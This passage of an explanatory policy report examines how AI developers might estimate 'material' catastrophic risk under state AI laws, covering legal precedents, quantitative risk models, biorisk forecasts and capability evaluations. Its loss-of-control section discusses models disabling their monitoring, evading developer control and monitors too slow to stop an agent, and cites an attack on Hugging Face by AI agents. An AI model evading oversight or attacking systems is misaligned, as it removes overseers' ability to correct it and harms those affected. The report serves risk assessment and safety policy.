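SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, so securities law may be the closest analogy for "material". In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company called Basic had publicly denied that it was negotiating a merger, and shareholders who sold after the denials sued when the merger went ahead. The US Supreme Court had to decide when merger talks, which may fail, are important enough that a company can't mislead investors about them.

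The lower courts had disagreed, with some treating merger talks as immaterial until the two companies had agreed in principle on the price and structure of the deal. The Supreme Court rejected that rule and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on weighing both its probability and its magnitude for the company. An unlikely merger can therefore be material if it would transform the company. The general test is whether a reasonable investor would consider the information important. The test exists partly to avoid burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

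For SB 53, a court could replace the investor with a reasonable reader of a transparency report, such as an emergency planner. That reader would almost certainly want to know about a 1 in 100 yearly chance of 50 deaths. A 1 in 1,000,000 chance would probably be trivial to a planner, though perhaps not if the event were a pandemic. At 1 in 10,000 the answer is unclear, because *Basic* sets no numerical threshold.

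Securities rules require companies that sell shares to the public to describe the material factors that make the investment risky. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund, Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A developer could find it awkward to warn investors about a danger and then call it immaterial in a transparency report. The two positions can be consistent, because investors care about the company's total losses across all its models, whereas a transparency report covers harm to anyone from one model.

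### "Significant risk" in the Benzene case

*Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, is the case that includes actual odds. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the workplace air limit for benzene, a chemical that causes leukemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Four of the nine justices, a plurality, concluded that the agency first had to show a "significant risk" at the existing limit.

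Justice John Paul Stevens illustrated the idea with two examples. A one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, he wrote, but a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly breathing gasoline vapor that contained benzene carried a one in a thousand chance of death. He added that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket". The two risks differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens didn't say where between them a risk becomes significant.

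Both examples describe the risk to one exposed person, whereas the state laws concern one incident that harms many people. A 1 in 100 yearly chance of an incident that kills 50 people means an average of half a death a year. Spread over about 340 million Americans, that gives each person a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 680 million, close to Stevens's example of a negligible risk. But if a court compared his figures with the chance of the incident itself, 1 in 100 would be ten times his example of a significant risk. The second comparison makes more sense for laws about mass casualties, because almost any catastrophe looks negligible when averaged over a whole country.

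The table applies all these readings to an incident with 50 deaths. The results for *Bigbee* and *Basic* are judgment calls because neither case gives a number.

| Reading | 1 in 100 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable, as in *Bigbee* | Yes | Probably | Arguable |
| Hand formula: most a developer would have to spend each year to remove the risk | $6.5 million | $65,000 | $650 |
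| Material, as in *Basic* | Almost certainly | Arguable | Probably not |
| Significant, comparing the Benzene odds with the chance of the incident | Yes | Between the two examples | Between the two examples |
| Significant, comparing them with the chance of death for each American | Almost certainly not | No | No |

A developer that estimated a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe would have a weak case for calling the risk immaterial. If it estimated 1 in 10,000, it could make a respectable legal argument that the risk is material or that it isn't.

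### What the probability is a probability of

Even a precise number wouldn't settle the matter, because the laws don't specify what the developer should count.

The text favors assessing each model's risk separately, rather than the company's total risk, because the definition refers to a developer's activities with "a frontier model" and the transparency report covers the model being released. But if a company has ten models in use, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them will is about 1 in 100. The company could call each model's risk immaterial even if a 1 in 100 risk from a single model would be material.

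The statutes don't set a period for measuring the risk, which could be one year or the model's whole life. A 1 in 100 chance each year becomes nearly 1 in 10 over a decade. The choice of period matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw them and copies may stay in use indefinitely.

A developer could defend counting either the total risk of attacks its model contributes to or only the risk the model adds, because "materially contribute" doesn't clearly mean "cause something that would not otherwise have happened". Suppose the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack is 2 in 10,000 without the model and 3 in 10,000 with it. The model adds 1 in 10,000. But if every attacker would use the model, it might contribute to all the attacks, including those that would have succeeded without it, so the developer could count the full 3 in 10,000.

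The statutes list dangerous capabilities before safeguards among a framework's topics, which suggests that the developer should first assess the risk without safeguards. But the decision to release depends on whether the safeguards are adequate, and therefore on the risk that remains with them in place.

The effects of these choices multiply. For example, a company might have three models, each in service for five years. After safeguards, each model has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe. The safeguards stop nine attacks in ten, and half of the remaining risk would exist without the model. The company could report a risk of 1 in 20,000 if it counted only the added risk from one model in one year, after safeguards. If it counted the total risk from all three models over five years, before safeguards, it would report about 1 in 67. Both figures accurately describe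 the same company, but only 1 in 67 is clearly material under *Basic*.

A developer also has to decide whether to judge the risks of biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control only separately or also together, as under the European code.

### Whether a vague standard can guide a release

Vague standards are common in law, and they often work. Negligence law has required "reasonable" care for well over a century, and people drive cars, build bridges and practice medicine under that standard. Judges refine such words case by case. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), for example, the Supreme Court held that reports of patients losing their sense of smell after using a cold remedy could be material to investors even without statistically significant evidence that the product was responsible. A rule requiring statistical significance would have excluded those reports. Developers of frontier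 models face the same kind of thin early evidence, and a "material" standard can accommodate it as methods improve.

A vague term is also less dangerous in a disclosure law than in a ban. A developer that is unsure whether a risk is material can assess and report it anyway, and SB 53 excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates the law "vague" on safety because it lacks mandates such as a ban on dangerous releases, so defining "material" wouldn't change the rating.

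Courts refine standards by deciding cases, and most negligence cases begin with an injury. Lawsuits over thousands of car accidents have clarified what reasonable care means for drivers. For catastrophic AI risk, the first comparable case might come only after more than 50 people had died. A case could arise earlier if, say, an employee sued over retaliation for reporting a danger. But the court might only have to decide whether the employee had reasonable cause for concern, not how likely a material risk must be. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports lawyers' doubts about suits to stop AI risks before a disaster. Irreplaceable Education Fund's suit attempts this, but under unfair competition law.

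Rulings after a disaster may also be a poor guide to decisions made before one. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) by giving people evidence about whether a city should protect a property from flooding. Three quarters of those who judged the evidence in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify more precautions, but most of those who learned that a flood had occurred found the decision not to take them negligent. A developer that sincerely estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack could also be found negligent if the attack happened.

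Relying on courts to decide how likely a risk must be is harder to justify here than in most areas of law, at least for risks in the middle of the range. Even without setting a probability, New York's office could resolve much of the uncertainty before any lawsuit by specifying the period over which to measure risk, the baseline to compare it with, and whether safeguards count. Until a regulator does so, a developer that writes down its own number takes a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. The nonprofits' complaint already uses executives' spoken odds against their companies, and a written estimate of 1 in 1,000 would be more useful to a plaintiff than the word "low".

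## Estimating the probability of crossing a harm threshold

Frontier models have no history of catastrophes from which a developer could calculate a probability, so risk analysts break the question into smaller ones: how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would try, how often they would succeed, and how much harm a successful attack would do. There is at least some evidence on each.

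### The calculation

Take one kind of attack. N is the number of people or groups who would attempt it, a is the number of attempts each makes in a year, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and q is the chance that a successful attack causes more harm than the threshold. Multiplying them gives r, the expected number of qualifying incidents per year:

r = N × a × s × q

The exceedance probability is the chance that at least one incident in a stated period causes more than a stated amount of harm. For one year it is:

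P = 1 − exp(−r)

The term exp(−r) is the chance of no qualifying incident during the year, assuming that incidents happen independently and at a steady rate. P and r are almost equal when r is small, but they diverge as incidents become more common. An average of one incident a year gives only a 63 percent chance of at least one in a given year, because some years would have two or more and others none. For a longer period, the analyst multiplies r by the number of years before applying the formula.

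The numbers in this example are invented. Twenty groups want to carry out a certain attack, and each tries once every two years, which makes 10 attempts a year. Of these attempts, 0.2 percent succeed, and 30 percent of successes kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. So r is 20 × 0.5 × 0.002 × 0.3 = 0.006, and the exceedance probability is about 0.6 percent a year. A developer then releases a model that all 20 groups use, and the success rate rises to 0.5 percent. The exceedance probability rises to about 1.5 percent a year, so the model has added about 0.9 percentage points.

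The table keeps the other three inputs fixed and changes only the success rate.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected qualifying incidents per year (r) | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.0015 | 0.15% |
| 0.2% | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 0.015 | 1.5% |
| 3% | 0.09 | 8.6% |

The result rises almost in proportion to the success rate, which is very hard to measure. At a rate of 0.2 percent, an attack would succeed about once in 50 years, and the chance of 20 years without a success would be 67 percent. That chance would be 90 percent at a rate of 0.05 percent, but only 1 in 400 at 3 percent. A record without successes can therefore rule out a high success rate but can't distinguish between low ones, and it covers only attackers who didn't have the model.

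Uncertainty about an input also changes the estimate. If the developer thinks success rates of 0.05 percent and 3 percent are equally likely, its probability of a qualifying incident is the average of the results for the two rates, about 4.4 percent. Using the geometric mean of the rates, about 0.4 percent, would instead give about 1.2 percent. Most of the risk comes from the high end of the range, so a developer that reports only a middling estimate may understate the risk several times over.

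### Where the inputs come from

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published a complete six-step procedure in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies them to cyberattacks.

1. Choose the scenarios. Attackers, targets and methods can combine in hundreds of ways. SaferAI picked nine combinations, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a major state.
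2. Build a risk model for each scenario from four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. SaferAI splits the chance of success into stages, such as breaking into a network and moving through it, using a public catalog of tactics called MITRE ATT&CK.
3. Estimate the baseline risk by giving each factor the value it would have if AI were no real help to attackers.
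4. Choose indicators of what a model can do. SaferAI used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench.
5. Estimate the uplift by asking experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates into a distribution for the scenario's total risk.

The baseline is hard to estimate even for cybercrime, which happens every day, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a report from the research nonprofit GovAI, notes that published totals vary widely. It estimates the damage at $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use this estimate as their baseline in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Jackson, Raman and colleagues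 (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, expect the problem to get worse as attackers adopt AI, because researchers will have fewer attacks without it to compare against.

SaferAI estimates the uplift through expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting probability judgments from specialists. Each expert privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the extremes. The group then discusses its answers with a facilitator, and everyone privately answers again, in a form of the Delphi method. Asking for the extremes and a separate confidence level is meant to counter the usual tendency to give ranges that are too narrow.

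Collecting expert estimates is slow. One scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, had ten factors and five levels of task difficulty, so a full set was 50 estimates per expert in each round, though SaferAI skipped factors that were already near their maximum. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and the nine who agreed to take part covered only that scenario. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

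There is some evidence that specialists can do more than guess. SaferAI tested a reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in a baseline model, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. But in the ransomware study, one expert estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of task difficulty.

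### How the estimates combine

SaferAI represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which, with a rule for the probability of each. In a technique called Monte Carlo sampling, a computer then draws a random value for every factor from the experts' ranges, calculates the total and repeats this many times. This produces a spread of possible totals instead of a single figure. Each draw uses one expert's answers throughout, which preserves any tendency of that expert to give high or low estimates.

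An attacker has to get through every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If there are five stages and an attacker has a 70 percent chance at each, the attack succeeds 17 percent of the time. If AI modestly raises each chance, to 80 percent, the overall success rate nearly doubles, to 33 percent.

Multiplication can also give a badly wrong estimate when the factors are related. Suppose 10 percent of attackers can get past the first stage and 10 percent can get past the second. If the two abilities are unrelated, 1 percent get past both, but if the same people have both abilities, 10 percent do. SaferAI handles this by asking for the chance of success at each stage given success at the previous stage.

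It doesn't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, but an easier attack will probably attract more people. In the invented example, if the higher success rate also attracted another 20 groups, the exceedance probability would be about 3 percent instead of 1.5 percent. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues conclude that most current models rely on the assumption that their factors are independent, and that this is rarely justified. The assumption gets harder to check as a model includes more factors, because five factors form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

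In seven of SaferAI's nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI available in autumn 2025 than without AI. It was lower in the other two, ransomware against large companies and state espionage. The simulated experts explained the decrease by saying that AI tools would create friction for skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the highest values and lowered the average, so at least part of the decrease is probably an artifact of the method.

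SaferAI compared human and simulated experts' estimates for the ransomware scenario. Their probabilities differed by only 6 percent on average, but the simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70 percent lower. Such gaps compound when the factors are multiplied. If three factors are each 70 percent lower, their product is 97 percent lower. In places, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated one. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, although they think the models can help to rank risks and identify where defenses would do the most good.

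SaferAI's figures also assume that attackers have full use of the AI model's abilities, so they describe the risk before safeguards. A developer could add a factor for the chance that an attacker gets around the safeguards. If only one in five of the hypothetical groups did so and the rest continued without the model's help, the model would add about 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk instead of 0.9.

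### Annual losses and single incidents

The cyber models report expected losses per year, whereas the state laws concern the harm from a single incident. The same expected loss can correspond to very different probabilities that an incident crosses the $1 billion threshold. Expected losses of $2 billion a year could come from 2,000 separate thefts of $1 million, each far below the threshold, or from a 1 in 50 chance of a $100 billion disaster, in which case the exceedance probability is 2 percent.

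Real crime figures look much more like the thefts. In 2024 the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. That total is more than 16 times the states' threshold, but the average complaint was for about $19,000. Anterola and colleagues, who cite these figures, also calculate expected annual harm and acknowledge that this doesn't match California's law.

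Converting a yearly loss into an exceedance probability requires q, the share of successful attacks that cross the threshold, and q depends on the rarest and largest events. Suppose damage follows a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by a constant factor. If that factor is 10, then 1 in 1,000 attacks that cause at least $1 million in damage will cause at least $1 billion. With a factor of about 3, the share is about 1 in 30, and with a factor of about 30, it is about 1 in 30,000. An analyst with data on ordinary attacks but none on disasters could easily choose the wrong factor.

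Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a certain amount, and that people find extreme events hard to estimate intuitively. The methodology paper warns that SaferAI's approach probably underestimates risk when rare disasters account for much of the harm, and Murray and colleagues recommend modeling such disasters separately.

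*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) comes closer to the legal question. A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. The paper estimates that the WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, respectively. Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) how likely it was that at least one worm attack would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. Respondents considered two scenarios. In the first, AI stopped improving. In the second, freely downloadable models let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write the kind of powerful attack code that WannaCry and NotPetya used. The median probability was roughly three times as high in the second scenario.

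This is a true exceedance probability for a single incident, but not the one in the statutes. The amount is ten times the states' threshold, and it measures economic damage, which may be broader than property damage. The attack may also fall outside the definition if a hacker releases the worm personally, because of that human involvement. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, so the result can't be much more precise than "roughly tripled".

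### Forecasts of biological attacks

Biological attacks have been so rare that estimates of their probability depend mainly on judgment. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the yearly chance that a person acting alone, or a very small group, would deliberately cause an epidemic. His model has six factors, from the number of people with relevant training to the number of deaths. He drew on past cases, comparisons with other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews, then changed some inputs to represent AI that substantially helps with laboratory work and planning. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed his report and gave their own estimates.

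It is simpler to ask people for the total probability directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how their estimates would change if AI reached certain test results, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

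The institute's researchers then surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, as Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Respondents estimated the risk of an outbreak that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and how that risk would change if a controlled trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed at laboratory tasks. The table gives the central estimates.

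| Source | Event | Yearly chance without the stated AI ability | Yearly chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% |

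The figures are surprisingly close, but they aren't independent. Righetti's reviewers could see his report, and the institute behind the two larger surveys also helped run his. His own 90 percent ranges are wide, at 0.02 to 1.4 percent without the AI help and 0.15 to 13 percent with it. The sevenfold increase between his central estimates may be more reliable than either estimate, because some of the same uncertain inputs affect both.

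A developer can't use any of these numbers directly in a transparency report, because they describe the risk to the world from all sources and the developer has to assess one model. An attack that killed 60 people would cross the states' threshold but wouldn't count in either of the larger surveys, so the chance of crossing the legal threshold must be higher than the chance of the events those surveys covered. Parry and colleagues also counted accidental releases of a pathogen, many of which would have nothing to do with AI.

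The 2025 survey does show how much safeguards might matter. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent. That estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies kept their models' weights private and safeguarded the models against misuse, and if companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. A developer controls only the measures for its own models, so it couldn't credit them with the whole reduction.

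Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical limit for biological risk and concluded that the evidence was too limited. That conclusion seems right for a limit that regulators would enforce. But a median estimate above 1 in 1,000 from a group of informed people is still useful evidence for a developer deciding whether to take the risk seriously, even if the true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

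### Testing the forecasters

Researchers can't score a forecast of a rare catastrophe after a year or two, but they can check the same people's answers to easier questions. Most participants in the 2025 study thought AI wouldn't match the top virology team until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The hypothetical condition attached to the experts' 1.5 percent estimate was therefore met almost as soon as they considered it.

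Something similar happened with the worms. The median expert expected AI to provide the specified help with attack code in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos model was dramatically better at this than earlier models, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both forecasts conservative.

Participants in the later biology survey erred in the other direction, overestimating how well novices would do with AI. They predicted the result of a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks, some with mid-2025 AI models and some with only the internet. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the AI group would complete the three main tasks. Only about 5 percent did, compared with about 7 percent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The virologists' median forecast for the AI group was 40 percent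 and the superforecasters' was 16 percent, but both sets of forecasters were small, so this comparison is noisy.

The experts therefore expected high test scores later than they came, and overestimated how soon models would give practical help. These errors would partly cancel out in an estimate of total risk, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly. After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The group's median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. This change was small given how surprising the result was, perhaps because novices' laboratory skill is only one of many factors that affect the risk of an outbreak. The trial tested models that were more than a year old by late 2026, so it is weak evidence about newer ones.

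### Why loss of control resists the method

The formula assumes that somebody is attempting an attack. If the danger is that a model evades its developer's control, the model takes the attacker's place, and it's unclear what to count as an actor or an attempt. A million running copies of a model have the same weights, so if one would disable its monitoring in a particular situation, the others probably would too, which means they aren't independent actors. Most of the uncertainty is about the single fact of how that model behaves in situations nobody has tested.

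Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, conclude that the quantitative method fails at every stage when applied to loss of control. There is no agreed way to divide a loss of control into steps, there are no past catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and tests of how models are inclined to behave are too immature to supply the missing numbers. SaferAI is more optimistic. Murray and colleagues believe their method can extend to loss of control, though they concede that loss of control has no baseline in the usual sense, since a model can't escape in a world without AI. They have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. Jakub Kryś, who worked on SaferAI's cyber models, also co-wrote the more skeptical paper.

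The absence of past catastrophes provides little reassurance. Even if catastrophes happened once a year on average, there would be a 5 percent chance of going three years without one. An analyst could start from the rate of smaller events, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but would then have to estimate what share of such events would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The resulting probability would depend almost entirely on that estimate.

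Experts can also estimate the total probability without dividing it into steps. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from 37 countries estimated how likely different levels of harm were over five years, for risks that included failures of AI systems themselves. Such estimates concern AI in general, so a developer would still have to work out how much of the risk comes from its own model.

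Carlucci and colleagues instead use methods that don't need probabilities, taken from aviation and other safety-critical industries. An analyst maps the people, software and procedures that are supposed to keep an AI agent under control, then looks for ways each could fail. For example, a monitoring system that takes 30 minutes to raise an alarm may be too slow for an agent that can change a company's software in seconds. The resulting list of weaknesses to fix could satisfy the state laws, but a signatory of the European code still needs a probability estimate and will probably have to give one as a word such as "unlikely" or as a very wide range.

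### The objection of false precision

A figure such as 0.3 percent can be mistaken for a measurement when it is a summary of guesses. In the survey of 77 forecasters, the middle half of the first-round answers ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range that the median does not show. Formal models do not guarantee agreement either. Righetti cites two analyses of nuclear terrorism that used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions.

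Murray and colleagues reply that publishing numbers lets experts pinpoint where they disagree. For example, two experts might both put the yearly chance of an attack that crosses the harm threshold at 0.6 percent. The first expects 200 attempts a year with a 0.01 percent success rate, and the second expects 2 attempts with a 1 percent success rate. Both think 30 percent of successful attacks would cross the threshold. If a new model gives every attacker a 1 percent chance of success, the first expert's estimate rises to 45 percent, while the second's stays at 0.6 percent. If both had written only "low", nobody would have noticed that they disagreed about whether to release the model.

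Halstead and Righetti report a disagreement of this kind in the worm survey. Experts and superforecasters broadly agreed on the size of the total risk but disagreed considerably about how willing states would be to launch such attacks and how capable mid-level hackers were. Researchers can investigate both questions. Halstead and Righetti recommend reading their results as orders of magnitude, and they consider explicit estimates, even deeply uncertain ones, preferable to intuition alone.

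Numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and the damage hardly changes, the modelers have to revisit their assumptions. A prediction that AI will increase damage "significantly" is too vague to test. Testing predictions against outcomes works better for ordinary cybercrime, which produces data every year, than for pandemics.

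The reply is convincing if a developer publishes the inputs and the range along with the result. The criticism is fair if the developer publishes only a figure such as "0.3 percent," because readers can't see any disagreement behind it. Agreement among experts doesn't prove that an estimate is accurate. Forecasts of outbreak risk moved much closer together in the second round of the 77-person survey, but by then the participants had seen both one another's answers and the trial's result, and some may have moved toward the group.

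A more serious problem is that an estimate covers only the scenarios its analysts thought to include. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the main limitation of current risk analysis, rather than the difficulty of assigning probabilities, because people tend to imagine future disasters that resemble past ones. SaferAI favored scenarios based on historically common attacks, which made the baselines easier to estimate but left out most new kinds of attack. Carpenter and colleagues propose that analysts systematically invent catastrophic scenarios and have specialists estimate the likelihood and damage of each, much as an insurer would. Even then, if a developer lists nine unrelated scenarios and correctly puts each at 0.1 percent, the combined figure of about 0.9 percent is only a minimum for the full risk, and the calculation can't show how much higher that risk is.

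## What evaluations contribute to the estimate

Most of what a developer can measure before a release concerns the chance that an attempted attack succeeds, which is one input to the probability calculation. Developers have much less evidence on how many people would attempt an attack, and almost none on how many people a successful attack would harm. The table lists the evidence a developer can have for each input by launch day.

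| Input | Evidence available before release | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors and attempts | Threat intelligence; misuse of earlier models | How many new people the model would encourage |
| Share of attempts that get the model's help | Testers' efforts to get past the safeguards | How long real attackers would keep trying; theft of the model |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Benchmarks, expert ratings, trials with people | Complete attempts under real conditions |
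| How often the model acts without permission | Behavioral tests; monitoring of use inside the company | Very rare behavior; behavior that appears only outside tests |
| Share of successes that cross the harm threshold | Almost nothing | The number of people a success would harm |

The cybersecurity experts who worked with Murray and colleagues disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about the probability of success. Part of that difference arises because a probability can't go above 1. Still, more testing of the usual kind would mostly improve estimates of the probability of success, where experts already disagree least.

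### Tests of knowledge and skill

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score models. One of the best known in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. It covers practical virology problems and includes images. Virologists averaged 22.1 percent on it. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent in September 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model and Claude Fable 5.1, the same model with stronger safeguards.

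A score 2.6 times the experts' average doesn't make an attack 2.6 times as likely to succeed. Low scores used to be more informative than high ones are now. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, explains that companies could once help rule out a danger by showing that their models did worse than experts. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so companies can no longer make that argument. The virology test isn't saturated, because models still get many questions wrong, but it can no longer show that they do worse than experts.

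Small differences between scores mean little. After Anthropic updated its version of the virology test, Claude Opus 5's score went from 59 to 55 percent and Claude Mythos 5's from 56 to 59, which reversed their ranking. Anthropic also plans to retire a test in which a model designs DNA sequences that evade suppliers' safety screening, because the automatic grader can pass designs that wouldn't work and reject some that might. On a third test, of AI-run influence campaigns, the score fell in the range that Anthropic associates with dangerous ability, but the company called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people.

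Developers are replacing older tests with harder or more realistic ones. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine laboratory tasks based on raw experimental data. Older tests often use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, which can leave out the failed experiments and conflicting results of ordinary laboratory work.

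Experts can also judge a model by working with it on a dangerous scenario and rating its help. In September, the biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. With so few raters, one more chemist could change the chemistry result considerably. None of these ratings converts into a probability of success.

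Cyber tests are closer to the real activity than biology tests are, because a model can attack software in a closed environment and no one needs laboratory skills. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The model's solo performance also matters more here than in biology, because the state laws count a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. But a closed test environment doesn't usually have a security team to notice and stop the intrusion, and a high score doesn't show whether the targets would be worth $1 billion.

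### Models that get too little time

A low score may mean only that the testers didn't give the model enough time, computing power or guidance, a problem called under-elicitation. It matters most when a developer relies on a test to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

Anthropic uses a task from the company Dyno Therapeutics to check for skills relevant to new biological weapons. A model has to predict how RNA sequences will perform and design better ones. The 57 human participants had up to two or three hours. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that models got two hours of computing and a million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Anthropic then ran a version with 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from earlier attempts. Mythos 5 improved on every measure except its predictions across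 all sequences.

The test changed the budget and the starting material together, so it can't show how much each helped. It does show that the two-hour score wasn't the model's limit. An attacker could also work for weeks and learn from failures. A more convincing test would raise the budget step by step until the score stopped improving, and the developer would publish the score at each step.

Safety training can lower scores too, so developers often test a "helpful-only" version of a model, without the training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the dangerous biology tasks, though the company doesn't think this changed its conclusions.

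### Trials with people

A controlled trial compares people who have the model with similar people who don't. Researchers often call the difference uplift, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes as a change in human performance attributable to AI access. This is narrower than the uplift in a risk model. Everyone in a trial has agreed to attempt the task, so the trial can't show whether AI would persuade more people to try.

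The newest trials test planning. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial for the developer Reflection. Novices used either Reflection's Beam model or a rival model, Kimi K3, to write a plan for reconstructing a virus, and specialists graded the plans against 14 indicators. The result wasn't statistically significant, and nobody checked whether the plans would work in a laboratory. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

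Anthropic ran a planning exercise twice in 2026, pairing biologists with people skilled at using AI and giving each team 16 hours to design a defense against an engineered crop disease. In June, two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one. In September, two specialist teams narrowly beat three generalist teams overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart. Both results suggest that the model makes up for much of the missing expertise. But neither run included a group without AI, so the exercise can't measure how much the model improved anyone's work. Graders estimated that the June plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

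In Anthropic's June chemistry trial, seven chemists used the model and a comparison group of only three used the internet alone. In a separate exercise, five three-person teams used the model to plan a biological attack. They reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much clearer effect on work that people can do entirely on a computer. In the study, 57 novices worked on problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

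The AI models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were getting less out of them than they could have. A trial result can therefore become outdated as people learn to use the same model better. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that system cards report scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together, with confidence intervals. Readers could then see how much better people might do with the model.

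### The laboratory trial and its reanalysis

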